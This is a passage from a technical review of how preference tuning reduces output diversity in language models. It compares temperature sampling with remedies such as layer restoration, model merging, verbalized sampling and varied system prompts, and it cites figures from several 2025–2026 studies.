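Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from SPL when they used it as a baseline for their own methods in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. SPL produced more diverse output than standard preference tuning in most cases. But on Llama 3.1 8B its output was the least diverse of all the methods compared, and on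 both Llama models its quality was lower than before training.

This is less damaging to SPL than it looks. One of the new methods, QEMPO-KL, was more diverse than standard preference tuning on all four models. Its loss for training on preference pairs is

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right]\right)$$

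where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the reward and of closeness to the reference model. Collecting the terms in π gives exactly the SPL loss, with an entropy weight of (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and a cross-entropy weight of λ₂/λ₁. Pan and colleagues set 1/λ₁ to 0.004 and λ₂/λ₁ to 0.01, which makes the two weights 0.014 and 0.01 and the trained-in temperature 1.4. The same objective thus did well under one name and erratically under another, so the choice of weights or ordinary variation between training runs may explain SPL's poor results on the Llama models.

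## Base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 from T = 0 to 2

Slocum and colleagues compared ways of adding diversity to one DPO-trained model but did not include its base model. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, plotted base models and their chat versions on the same graphs, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 2. They tested two open model families, LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, at about 7 billion parameters. The LLaMA 2 chat model was trained with SFT and RLHF, and the Qwen 2.5 chat model with SFT, DPO and further reinforcement learning.

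Each model translated 500 Japanese texts into English and summarized 500 news articles. The researchers drew ten outputs per input, without truncation sampling and with a limit of 512 tokens. They measured lexical diversity as 1 minus Self-BLEU and semantic diversity as mean embedding distance. They scored quality automatically against reference texts, using COMET for translations and BERTScore for summaries. COMET is a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. BERTScore matches the words of a summary to those of the reference by the similarity of their embeddings.

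Raising the temperature generally increased diversity in both families. Quality held fairly steady up to T = 1 and dropped sharply above it. However, Yang and colleagues' base models had already lost exam accuracy between T = 0.6 and T = 1, probably because one wrong token can ruin a chain of reasoning but barely changes a translation's score.

The sharp drop in quality limits how much diversity a higher temperature can restore, because any diversity beyond what a chat model shows at T = 1 has to come from the range where quality is falling. The temperatures tested were 0.2 apart, so there may be only one or two useful settings between T = 1 and unreadable text.

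### How hypervolume scores a frontier

Sumita and colleagues summarize each frontier by its hypervolume. They plot diversity on one axis and quality on the other, and choose a reference point. Each setting that beats the reference point on both axes forms a rectangle with it, with the two points at opposite corners. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once.

For the reference point, they take the lower of the two models' diversity scores at T = 1 and the lower of their quality scores at T = 1. Suppose a base model has a diversity of 0.80 and a quality of 0.60, while its chat version has a diversity of 0.40 and a quality of 0.80. The reference is then a diversity of 0.40 and a quality of 0.60. This is what the chat model might score as it heats up:

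| Chat model | Diversity | Quality | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 × 0.20 = 0 |
| T = 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 |
| T = 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| T = 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.40 | none, quality too low |

The two rectangles overlap in an area of 0.005, so the hypervolume is 0.028. Sumita and colleagues report it in thousandths, which would make this 28.

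At T = 1.6, the chat model in this example is more diverse than its base model, but that setting adds nothing to its hypervolume because its quality has fallen below the base model's. Another chat model with only one useful setting, at a diversity of 0.80 and a quality of 0.67, would also have a hypervolume of 0.028. This second model would match the base model's diversity at better quality, which the first never does. Hypervolume can therefore rank two frontiers, but it can't show whether raising the temperature lets a chat model match its base model's diversity without falling below it in quality.

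### Heating the chat model or cooling the base model

As in the example, the LLaMA 2 chat model has better quality at T = 1 and the base model has more diversity. The chat model can therefore add area only when its temperature is raised above 1, and the base model only when its temperature is lowered below 1. The scores show which model is the better one to adjust for a compromise between quality and diversity.

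| LLaMA 2 hypervolume | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity, translation | 11.89 | 15.98 |
| Lexical diversity, summarization | 2.16 | 9.64 |
| Semantic diversity, translation | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| Semantic diversity, summarization | 2.83 | 3.34 |

Raising the chat model's temperature did better in all four comparisons, by a large margin for the wording of summaries and a small one for content. Sumita and colleagues did not test the differences between base and chat for significance. When they compared the same semantic translation scores with a third group of models, the confidence intervals extended about one point either way, so the 0.59 gap could easily be chance. The rows can't be compared with each other because each combines a different pair of scales.

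A positive score for the LLaMA 2 chat model means that some temperature above 1 made it more diverse than at T = 1 while keeping its quality score above the base model's at T = 1. As the example shows, the score does not measure how much of the diversity gap the higher temperature closed.

Most merged models, however, achieved combinations of lexical diversity and quality that no tested temperature matched. Sumita and colleagues made these models by joining the lower layers of a chat model to the upper layers of its base model, without further training. For 30 or 31 of the 31 merged LLaMA 2 models, depending on the task, no tested temperature of either original model did at least as well on both measures. The same was true of 21 or 26 of the 27 merged Qwen models. Testing more closely spaced temperatures might match a few of these results, but probably not this many. Some of the quality loss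 from raising the temperature therefore comes from the method itself and isn't necessary for greater diversity.

### Prompts without the chat format

The Qwen chat model scored 0.00 on all four hypervolumes. Its base model scored 0.00 on both lexical hypervolumes, and 11.99 for translation and 0.82 for summarization on the semantic ones. The zeros have an explanation other than raising the temperature having restored no diversity in the chat model.

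Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's request from the model's answer. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text without these markers, such as an instruction to translate, followed by the Japanese text and the word "Translation:". This format suits base models, and the researchers think it is the likely reason the Qwen chat model scored lower on quality than its base model in both tasks.

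The chat model also had less semantic diversity than its base model at T = 1. Because it was worse on both diversity and quality, its own T = 1 result became the reference point. It could then score above zero only if another temperature improved both at once. Raising the temperature generally lowers quality, and lowering the temperature reduces diversity, so a score of zero was almost certain, however much diversity a higher temperature restored.

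The zeros for lexical diversity are more informative because the base model also scored zero. It had better quality at T = 1, so it would have covered some area if its wording had also varied more than the chat model's. Its area was zero to two decimal places, so the chat model's wording must have varied about as much as the base model's, or more, at T = 1. On these prompts, this chat model had lost no lexical diversity for a higher temperature to restore.

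The missing chat format may also be partly responsible for this. The researchers scored everything a model wrote, so if a chat model added comments after its translation, those comments counted towards its diversity. The LLaMA 2 chat model had the same kind of prompts, so although its hypervolumes look more sensible, they may not describe the model as people normally use it.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. Sumita and colleagues measured diversity in stories and dialogues too, but only at T = 1. They did not score the quality of these, because many different stories can suit one prompt and similarity to a single reference is a poor measure of quality. The temperature frontiers therefore cover only translation and summarization, where the content is supposed to stay the same. Good translations of a text all mean the same thing, so a large embedding distance between them is often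 a sign of mistakes. If a chat model's translations are less semantically diverse than its base model's, it might just be translating better.

### Diversity among acceptable outputs

If much of a base model's diversity consists of bad answers, there is little point in restoring all of it. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* deals with this by counting only acceptable outputs. Its effective semantic diversity is

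$$\frac{\text{number of different acceptable outputs}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 work and all 4 do different things. It scores 4/32, or 12.5%. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 20 work but do only 8 different things. It scores 8/32, or 25%, even though its working programs repeat each other far more.

The main experiment used 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave open what to compute from it. Each model generated 32 programs per task. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all of those inputs. This avoids the need for a language-model judge.

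The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions of them tuned by SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The results below are effect sizes, the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation. A positive number means that the second group was more diverse:

| Comparison | All programs, bad ones earn nothing | Working programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Base, then preference-tuned | 1.29 | not tested |
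| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 2.49 | −3.12 |
| SFT, then all preference-tuned | 0.77 | −1.31 |

Preference-tuned models' lead over SFT models came mostly from reinforcement learning. DPO on its own had an effect size of 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

Among working programs (last column), preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models did. Preference tuning therefore narrowed what the models wrote, but they still scored higher because so many more of their programs worked. The analysis of working programs did not include base models, so it does not show how varied a base model's working programs are.

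The result also depends on how many outputs someone draws. Suppose 10% of a base model's programs work and are all different, while 80% of a tuned model's programs work but come from a pool of 12 equally likely ones. In 32 attempts, the base model gives about 3 different working programs and the tuned model about 11. In 320 attempts, the base model gives about 32 and the tuned model only 12. Someone who can generate thousands of programs and test them automatically may therefore want the base model's diversity.

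The study varied the temperature for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and the chat versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base model had the highest embedding distance, although very few of its programs worked. Effective diversity fell at very low and very high settings. But the highest temperature tested was about 1, so the study did not cover the range people would use to try to restore a chat model's diversity.

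### Stories, essays and brainstorming

For natural language, the same study replaced test runs with GPT-4.1-mini, which rated the quality of each answer and the similarity of pairs of answers. One version of effective diversity multiplies the diversity of a pair by the quality scores of both answers. Two stories with a diversity of 0.4 and a quality of 0.9 each would score 0.32, while two with a diversity of 0.8 and a quality of 0.3 each would score 0.07.

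The scores for individual models show how the balance shifts at each stage of training. These are averages over three prompt formats, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tulu is the open training recipe that West and Potts also used:

| Model | Diversity, ignoring quality | Quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 71.7 | 32.9 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu after SFT | 58.6 | 57.2 | 19.4 |
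| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu after DPO | 31.6 | 88.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full Tulu recipe | 28.2 | 89.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 51.0 | 28.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 78.1 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | 68.0 | 18.7 | 3.4 |

In the Tulu series, SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then raised quality by more than half and cut diversity by almost half, and the two changes cancelled out. This is hard to reconcile with the study's summary for creative writing, where preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations higher than SFT models.

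Both of Meta's chat models in the table had less effective diversity than their base models. Of these two pairs, Sumita and colleagues tested the Llama 2 pair. Its chat version scored below 20 for quality, which is low enough for a model built to follow instructions to suggest that the prompts suited it badly. Still, these results give no evidence that this chat model was already more usefully diverse than its base model and needed no remedy.

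The Tulu rows suggest a different use for temperature, because the DPO model has high quality but little diversity. If raising the temperature restored the SFT model's diversity of 58.6 while quality stayed at 80, effective diversity would rise to roughly 0.586 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 37.5%, about twice the score of any model in the table. If quality fell to 57, the result would be no better than stopping at SFT. Sumita and colleagues found a sharp drop above T = 1, which makes the first outcome look unlikely without truncation, but neither study measured this on stories.

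The effect of tuning on wording depended on the task. In programs, preference-tuned models had less lexical diversity than SFT models (effect size −0.83), and their code was more similar in structure. In creative writing, they had more lexical diversity than SFT models (effect size 1.48). Karouzos and colleagues also found that lexical diversity rose in one tuned Olmo model's creative writing, while its embedding distance fell. When a tuned model already varies its wording more than its base model does, it lacks variety of content, and a remedy that mostly changes wording would do little to restore that.

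### Several viewpoints in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, give another reason to question the base model as a target. They argue that a tuned model often puts into one answer what its base model spreads over several. In their example, someone asks what medicine to take for a cold. One base answer recommends acetaminophen, another recommends rest and fluids, and a third is a block of structured data listing doses. The chat model's answer covers painkillers, rest and fluids, and leaves out the block of data.

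They studied the same LLaMA 2 pair, with five answers to each question at T = 0.5. One set of questions consisted of 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. The other had 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage time better. They also tested the base model with a longer prompt that contained instructions and three example answers. Overlap is the number of different word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either:

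| Questions and model | Overlap between answers | Length in words | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| Contested, base with examples | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| Contested, chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended, base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended, base with examples | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
| Open-ended, chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |

On the contested questions, five base answers total about 185 words, less than half the length of a single chat answer. GPT-4 sorted the answers by the position they took. Most base answers took one side. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its position varied less between samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

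Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information that the chat model had dropped. They measured how much of each base answer's content was missing from a chat answer to the same question. GPT-4 tended to rate base answers as unhelpful when much of their content was missing from the chat answer. They conclude that tuning mostly removed irrelevant or low-quality material.

One of their two measures of missing content would produce this pattern anyway. It applies the word overlap from the table to a base answer and a chat answer. If a base answer has 20 different words and all of them occur in a chat answer with 200 different words, nothing is missing, but the overlap is only 0.1. Short answers therefore look new, and they also get low marks for helpfulness. The other measure, in which GPT-4 judged directly how much information was new, avoids this problem and showed the same trend. But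 GPT-4 also supplied the helpfulness ratings, and it may have marked down a brief answer that contained one unusual and valuable suggestion.

The argument works best for questions whose answers can be combined. A chat model can list five cold remedies in one reply, so a reader doesn't need five samples. But a two-sentence story about a doctor has room for only one plot, so a writer who wants sixteen plots needs sixteen different stories. Simulated survey respondents also have to disagree with each other, because the survey has no result if every one of them explains both sides.

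Lake and colleagues used only one temperature, so their experiment can't show how raising it would change the chat model's answers. It does give a better idea of how much diversity a higher temperature should restore. With three examples in its prompt, the base model's helpfulness on the contested questions rose from 2.21 to 4.00, and the overlap between its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23. The chat model's overlap was 0.36. By this measure, about a third of the gap between the two models disappears once the base model answers questions properly, and more than half disappears on the open-ended questions. The comparison is rough, because the examples also push the answers towards a common format and the answers differ in length. But a test that uses a base model without examples in its prompt as the target will overstate how much useful variety tuning removed, and will make a chat model sampled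 at a higher temperature look further from the target than it is.

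## Temperature against prompting and restored layers

Other remedies can be used to measure how much variety a higher temperature misses. If a new prompt gets more usable variety from the same tuned model than a higher temperature does, the extra variety survived tuning but raising the temperature did not recover it. Researchers have tried four such remedies on open-ended tasks. Three change the text the model works from, and the fourth restores some of the base model's layers. Only the experiments on the first of these include a base model.

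### Variety that a prompt can recover

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, start from the idea that a tuned model gives its most typical reply to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore produces a well-worn joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied list, because that is the typical reply to such a request.

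A test on poems compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with its Tulu versions, measuring diversity as mean embedding distance in percent. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the tuned model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout tuning, and after DPO it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

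Mean embedding distance favors verbalized sampling, though. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt in their creative-writing tests, five from each reply. Suppose a model gave the same five unrelated poems in all six replies. Only 75 of the 435 possible pairs of poems would be identical, so the set would score 83% of what 30 unrelated poems would score. A model that always gave the same single poem would score 0, although its replies would be just as predictable. The 66.8% figure therefore doesn't reliably show how many different poems the model produced.

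People also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), verbalized sampling raised the average rating for pairs of poems from 1.90 to 2.39, and for pairs of jokes from 1.83 to 3.01. Asking for a list without probabilities raised the average to 2.93 for jokes but only to 2.07 for poems.

The comparison between training stages did not vary the temperature. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality. For both models, verbalized sampling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than asking for one poem or a plain list, and adjusting the temperature as well improved the trade-off further. The test does not show what temperatures above 1.4 would have done. It also does not show how much of the original diversity either remedy restored, because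 neither model has a public base version to compare against.

### The same questions with different remedies

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replace a continuous block of a tuned model's layers with the same layers from its base model, without further training. They call this selective layer restoration. To choose the block, they ask the restored model for random digits and letters. They pick the block that makes the model spread probability most evenly over valid answers, as long as valid answers keep at least 90% of the probability they had in the tuned model.

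Their most useful test for judging temperature has 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park. They drew 128 answers to each and measured coverage, the share of the listed correct answers that appeared at least once. Coverage ignores nonsense, and a model can't raise it by repeating the same few answers. All the settings below use min-p with a threshold of 0.1, and verbalized sampling asks for four answers per reply:

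| Coverage of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, T = 1 | 20.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Tuned, T = 1.5 | 32.9% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Tuned, verbalized sampling, T = 1 | 36.5% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| Restored layers, T = 1 | 46.1% | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Restored layers, T = 1.5 | 61.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling, T = 1 | 64.3% | 31.7% | 36.3% |

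Raising the tuned model's temperature to 1.5 added between a quarter and a half as much diversity as restoring layers did at T = 1. It compared better with verbalized sampling on Llama and Gemma, where it came within four points, but on Qwen it added less than four points while verbalized sampling added sixteen.

These gaps show the diversity that T = 1.5 does not recover, but a higher temperature might recover more. At least 98% of the tuned models' answers were still correct at T = 1.5, so there was room to go higher. Using min-p with the same threshold, Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature to T = 4 before almost all the output became nonsense, and they were generating answers longer than the name of a park.

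Zhang, Wang and Soh also had the models write jokes, poems and stories. These are the mean embedding distances over 32 outputs per prompt:

| Task and model | Tuned, T = 1 | Tuned, T = 1.5 | Restored, T = 1 | Restored, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, Llama | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.332 | 0.406 |
| Jokes, Gemma | 0.208 | 0.278 | 0.294 | 0.331 |
| Poems, Llama | 0.144 | 0.170 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| Poems, Gemma | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.244 |
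| Stories, Llama | 0.274 | 0.314 | 0.366 | 0.406 |
| Stories, Gemma | 0.294 | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.405 |

The table omits Qwen because its published averages for poems and stories at T = 1 are identical, which looks like a copying error.

For jokes, raising the temperature alone achieved more than 80% of the gain from restoring layers. On Gemma's poems, it did slightly better than restored layers at T = 1. On Llama's poems and both models' stories, it achieved only 27% to 43% of the gain, so the fraction varied widely even within one study.

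### Thinking in fifteen languages

In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the language of that reasoning affects how varied the answers are. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* starts the reasoning with a short phrase in a chosen language, then switches the model back to English for the answer. Mixed sampling uses a different reasoning language for each of 15 answers.

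On NoveltyBench, a set of 100 open-ended prompts, a trained classifier grouped Qwen3-8B's answers that served the same purpose. At T = 0.6, reasoning in English gave an average of 4.3 groups from 15 answers, and mixing languages gave 6.6. Reasoning in Hebrew alone gave 6.2, so most of the gain did not require mixing languages.

In this test, English reasoning matched the mixture at T = 1, but only when sampled at T = 2.

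Temperature did worse on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The study measured the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | English, T = 0.6 | English, T = 1 | Request for novel answers, T = 0.6 | Mixed languages, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 48.4 |
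| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 73.3 |

The small gains at T = 1, which the study calls high temperature, fit what Yang and colleagues found about moderate settings. They don't show what T = 1.5 or T = 2 would have done. On the three Qwen models, asking for novel answers worked better than raising the temperature.

### When the gains add up

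Restoring layers still helps at high temperature, as it should if it reaches answers that temperature can't. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 added 13, 4 and 7 points of coverage to the tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and 16, 18 and 20 points to the versions with restored layers. So for all three models, the combined coverage gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. When diversity was measured by the entropy of the correct answers, the combined gain was larger than the sum for Qwen and Gemma but slightly smaller for Llama.

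Min-p may explain part of this, because an alternative may need both restored layers and a higher temperature to pass its cutoff. At a threshold of 0.1, the cutoff falls from 10% of the top token's original probability at T = 1 to 3.2% at T = 1.5. If tuning has left a good alternative only 2% as likely as the top token, it never appears at either temperature. If restoring layers raises that to 5%, the alternative still never appears at T = 1, but at T = 1.5 it is chosen 12% of the time when only those two tokens remain.

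By the same arithmetic, min-p may have limited how much diversity a higher temperature restored in the tuned models, because after heavy tuning the tokens it discards can include the useful alternatives.

Language mixing also adds to the diversity gained from temperature. In Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature increased diversity whether the model reasoned in English, in other languages, or in a mixture. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling can be combined with temperature as well, so three of the four methods can be used alongside it.

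System prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request, are the exception. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise many system prompts. They kept ten that made the tuned model behave as differently as possible while its answers stayed above a quality threshold. Each new answer uses one of the ten, chosen at random.

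They compared this with ordinary sampling from the unmodified instruction-tuned model, which they call "base sampling" although no base model is involved. The tests covered open-ended questions, creative writing and mathematics. Raising the temperature of ordinary sampling added little embedding diversity, with or without min-p. Temperature had a larger effect on the variety of wording, which was noticeably lower at low temperatures. With the ten system prompts, embedding diversity was higher than with ordinary sampling at every setting shown, and temperature hardly affected it.

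This may be partly because of how the measure works. With ten equally likely system prompts, two answers share a prompt only one time in ten. If each prompt always produced one answer, unrelated to the other nine, the average distance would be 90% of its maximum, and a higher temperature could add at most the remaining 10%. Real answers are not that far apart, but the example shows how varying the prompt can produce most of the diversity that people seek by raising the temperature.

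But the evidence about high temperatures is narrow. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B only from T = 0.5 to 0.9. Only Qwen3-1.7B was tested above 1, up to 1.5. This model almost always gave the same number in Ansari's test, so it may well respond unusually weakly to temperature. Qwen2.5 also gained the least coverage from a higher temperature in Zhang, Wang and Soh's experiment. Results on Qwen models may therefore understate how much temperature helps other models.

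### Whether quality was equal

A rival that adds more variety than temperature but writes worse answers may simply sit at another point on the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score quality and diversity from 1 to 5 at T = 0.7, where a quality of 3 means a competent answer to the request. These are the averages over three models and four sets of tasks:

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
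|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Min-p | 3.75 | 1.78 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| Ten system prompts, not optimised | 3.50 | 2.95 |
| Ten evolved system prompts | 3.30 | 3.43 |

Evolved prompts increased diversity a lot, with a moderate loss of quality. Ten prompts that a language model wrote without optimisation produced about two thirds of the increase with half the loss, so most of the benefit comes from simply varying the prompt. The judge scored diversity at only one temperature. In the plots based on embedding distance, the quality of ordinary sampling stayed high even at higher temperatures, which again suggests that the experiment could have raised the temperature further.

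Verbalized sampling scored below 3 for quality in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task set, and it scored 1.13 with Qwen3-1.7B on one set of writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues had found a milder drop in quality with the basic form of the method. The drop was smaller in larger models, and diversity rose 1.5 to 2 times as much in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in smaller models from the same families. Verbalized sampling seems safer for short answers, since at least 92% of them were correct in all three models that Zhang, Wang and Soh tested. For a long text from a small model, raising the temperature moderately may be the better choice.

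The experiments with restored layers come closest to comparing diversity at equal quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored poems and stories on ten aspects, for a maximum of 200 points. At T = 1.5, Llama's stories scored 102.9 with the tuned model and 102.6 with restored layers, and its poems scored 82.0 and 81.5, respectively. Restored layers gave clearly more diversity in both cases, so for this model, restoring layers recovered variety that a higher temperature did not, with almost no loss in judged quality.

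Surprisingly, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased these same scores for the tuned models' stories, from 93.4 to 102.9 for Llama and from 122.6 to 130.0 for Gemma. Sumita and colleagues found that quality fell above T = 1, but on other tasks and without truncation. Min-p probably prevented most of the damage here. The judge also partly rewards the variety that temperature adds, because one of the ten aspects it scores is how surprising and creative the text is.

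The study measured answer quality for language mixing only at T = 0.6, where Qwen3-8B scored 96.8 out of 100 with English reasoning and averaged 95.8 with the other languages. The study did not measure quality for the comparison most relevant to temperature, English at T = 2 against the mixture at T = 1, so garbled answers may account for some of the diversity at T = 2.

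## Ideas and conversations from chat models at the temperatures users can set

Developers usually keep the base version of a commercial chat model private, so researchers compare the chat model with people, or with itself at another temperature. These comparisons show how much variety a user gains by changing the temperature, but not how much preference tuning removed.

Users can also raise the temperature only as far as the developer allows, which in OpenAI's API is T = 2.

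### A weak link with novelty

Guides for users often describe temperature as a creativity setting. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested that description in 2024 by scoring model outputs at different temperatures for novelty, typicality, cohesion and coherence. According to the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), they found that higher temperature correlated weakly with novelty, moderately with incoherence, and not at all with typicality or cohesion.

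The weak correlation between temperature and novelty across the whole range is evidence against the idea that a higher temperature always makes a model more creative. It doesn't rule out a benefit from a moderate increase, because novelty might rise at first and then level off as the text becomes incoherent.

In an example from the University of New Mexico, a model asked for an unconventional cat name gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame" all six times at T = 0.2 and T = 0.7. At T = 1.4, its three answers were SpaghettiOs, Zorblax and Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews.

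A second request was for the opening sentence of the worst possible novel. At T = 1.4, Qwen3 14B wrote one sentence of more than 250 words, about a goat who believes he is heir to a manor, and another that used the phrase "exasperatingly exiguous" five times. The same setting produced a sentence described on the page as "arguably the sharpest entry in the entire set". These are only a few samples, but they suggest that a high temperature is more useful to someone who will read many answers and keep one than to someone who will use the first.

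### Product ideas from GPT-4o

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 50 MBA students who took part in an innovation contest in 2021, before chat models were common. The task was to invent physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers measured diversity as mean embedding distance.

They ran GPT-4o at T = 0, 0.5 and 1. Their regression uses similarity, so a negative coefficient means more diversity. Average similarity was 0.382 at T = 0. It was 0.008 lower at T = 0.5, which was not a significant change, and 0.061 lower at T = 1. Subtracting similarity from 1 puts these results on the same scale as the study's other comparisons:

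| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, T = 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, T = 0.5 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o, T = 1 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, T = 1, nearly identical student personas | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o, T = 1, personas of wealthy professionals | 0.731 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, default settings | 0.756 |
| Four models from different developers, pooled | 0.763 |
| People | 0.773 |

The two persona rows come from a separate comparison, in which people scored 0.779.

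Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 closed about 39% of the gap between GPT-4o and people, and nearly all of that gain came between 0.5 and 1. The ordinary GPT-4o run also used T = 1, so a user who starts there already has the gain. Terwiesch and colleagues found that output was often unstable above T = 1 and, rarely, nonsensical even at T = 1. For this task, raising the temperature within its practical range therefore leaves about 60% of the gap.

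The limit is probably low because the outputs are long. A list of 100 ideas of 40 to 80 words each runs to several thousand words. Jang and colleagues could run the same model at T = 1.5 on survey questions because each answer was only a choice among options.

The design may also understate the effect of temperature. For each model, Terwiesch and colleagues generated 20 lists of 100 ideas and drew 100 ideas at random from all 2,000. If all 20 lists were identical, fewer than 1% of the pairs in the sample would be copies of the same idea, and average similarity would rise by only about 0.006. The score therefore mostly reflects variety within a list, and a higher temperature could make the lists differ from each other without changing the score much.

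Diversity dropped sharply when GPT-4o wrote one idea in each of many separate sessions. Most experiments on per-input diversity also sample answers separately, and temperature might matter more in that setup than it did for lists.

### Relevant and irrelevant variation in the prompt

Terwiesch and colleagues also tried adding a random element to the prompt at T = 1. Some sessions began with a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Others had a design constraint, such as a product that folds flat to fit in an envelope, and others began with a Shakespeare sonnet. Personas and constraints clearly increased diversity, while the sonnets had a much smaller effect.

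The sonnets are the most similar of these to a higher temperature, because they add variation unrelated to the product. A persona or a constraint can steer the model toward a different product.

The gain in diversity depended heavily on the choice of personas. Personas of nearly identical first-year business students added only about 0.01 to GPT-4o's diversity, while personas of wealthy professionals added about 0.05, almost as much as raising the temperature from 0 to 1. Stranger personas were not always better, since a varied set of students produced more diverse ideas than a set that included a time traveler and a sentient cloud.

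Constraints increased diversity most when they were extreme but physically possible, such as fitting inside a walnut shell. Much of that gain was lost when they were impossible, such as running on happiness. GPT-4o was still less diverse than people with every set of personas and constraints.

Choosing another model could change diversity more than either method. At default settings, diversity ranged from 0.495 for o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organizers, to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. A pool with equal numbers of ideas from four developers' models was not significantly less diverse than the students' ideas.

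Matching people's diversity may not be the right goal, though. In an earlier part of the study, potential customers rated ideas that GPT-4 had generated at T = 0.7. Average purchase intent was 46% with the students' prompt, 49% when the prompt included good examples, and 40% for the students' ideas. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less customers wanted it. So some of the variety GPT-4 lacked came from ideas that few customers would buy. But some of the students' unusual ideas appealed to customers, since the students produced as many ideas above the median for both novelty and appeal as GPT-4 did.

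### Stories, slogans and unusual uses for a shoe

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, sampled one answer per request, so their results are easier to compare with the rest of the evidence on per-input diversity. They wanted to estimate how much ideas would overlap if many people asked the same model for help. Their main measure is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_{\mathrm{model}}}{1-\kappa_{\mathrm{people}}}$$

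where κ is the average over all pairs of answers of (1 + cosine similarity)/2. The halves cancel, so ρ is simply the model's mean embedding distance divided by people's. At ρ = 1, the model's answers are as varied as people's, and at ρ = 0.5 they are half as far apart.

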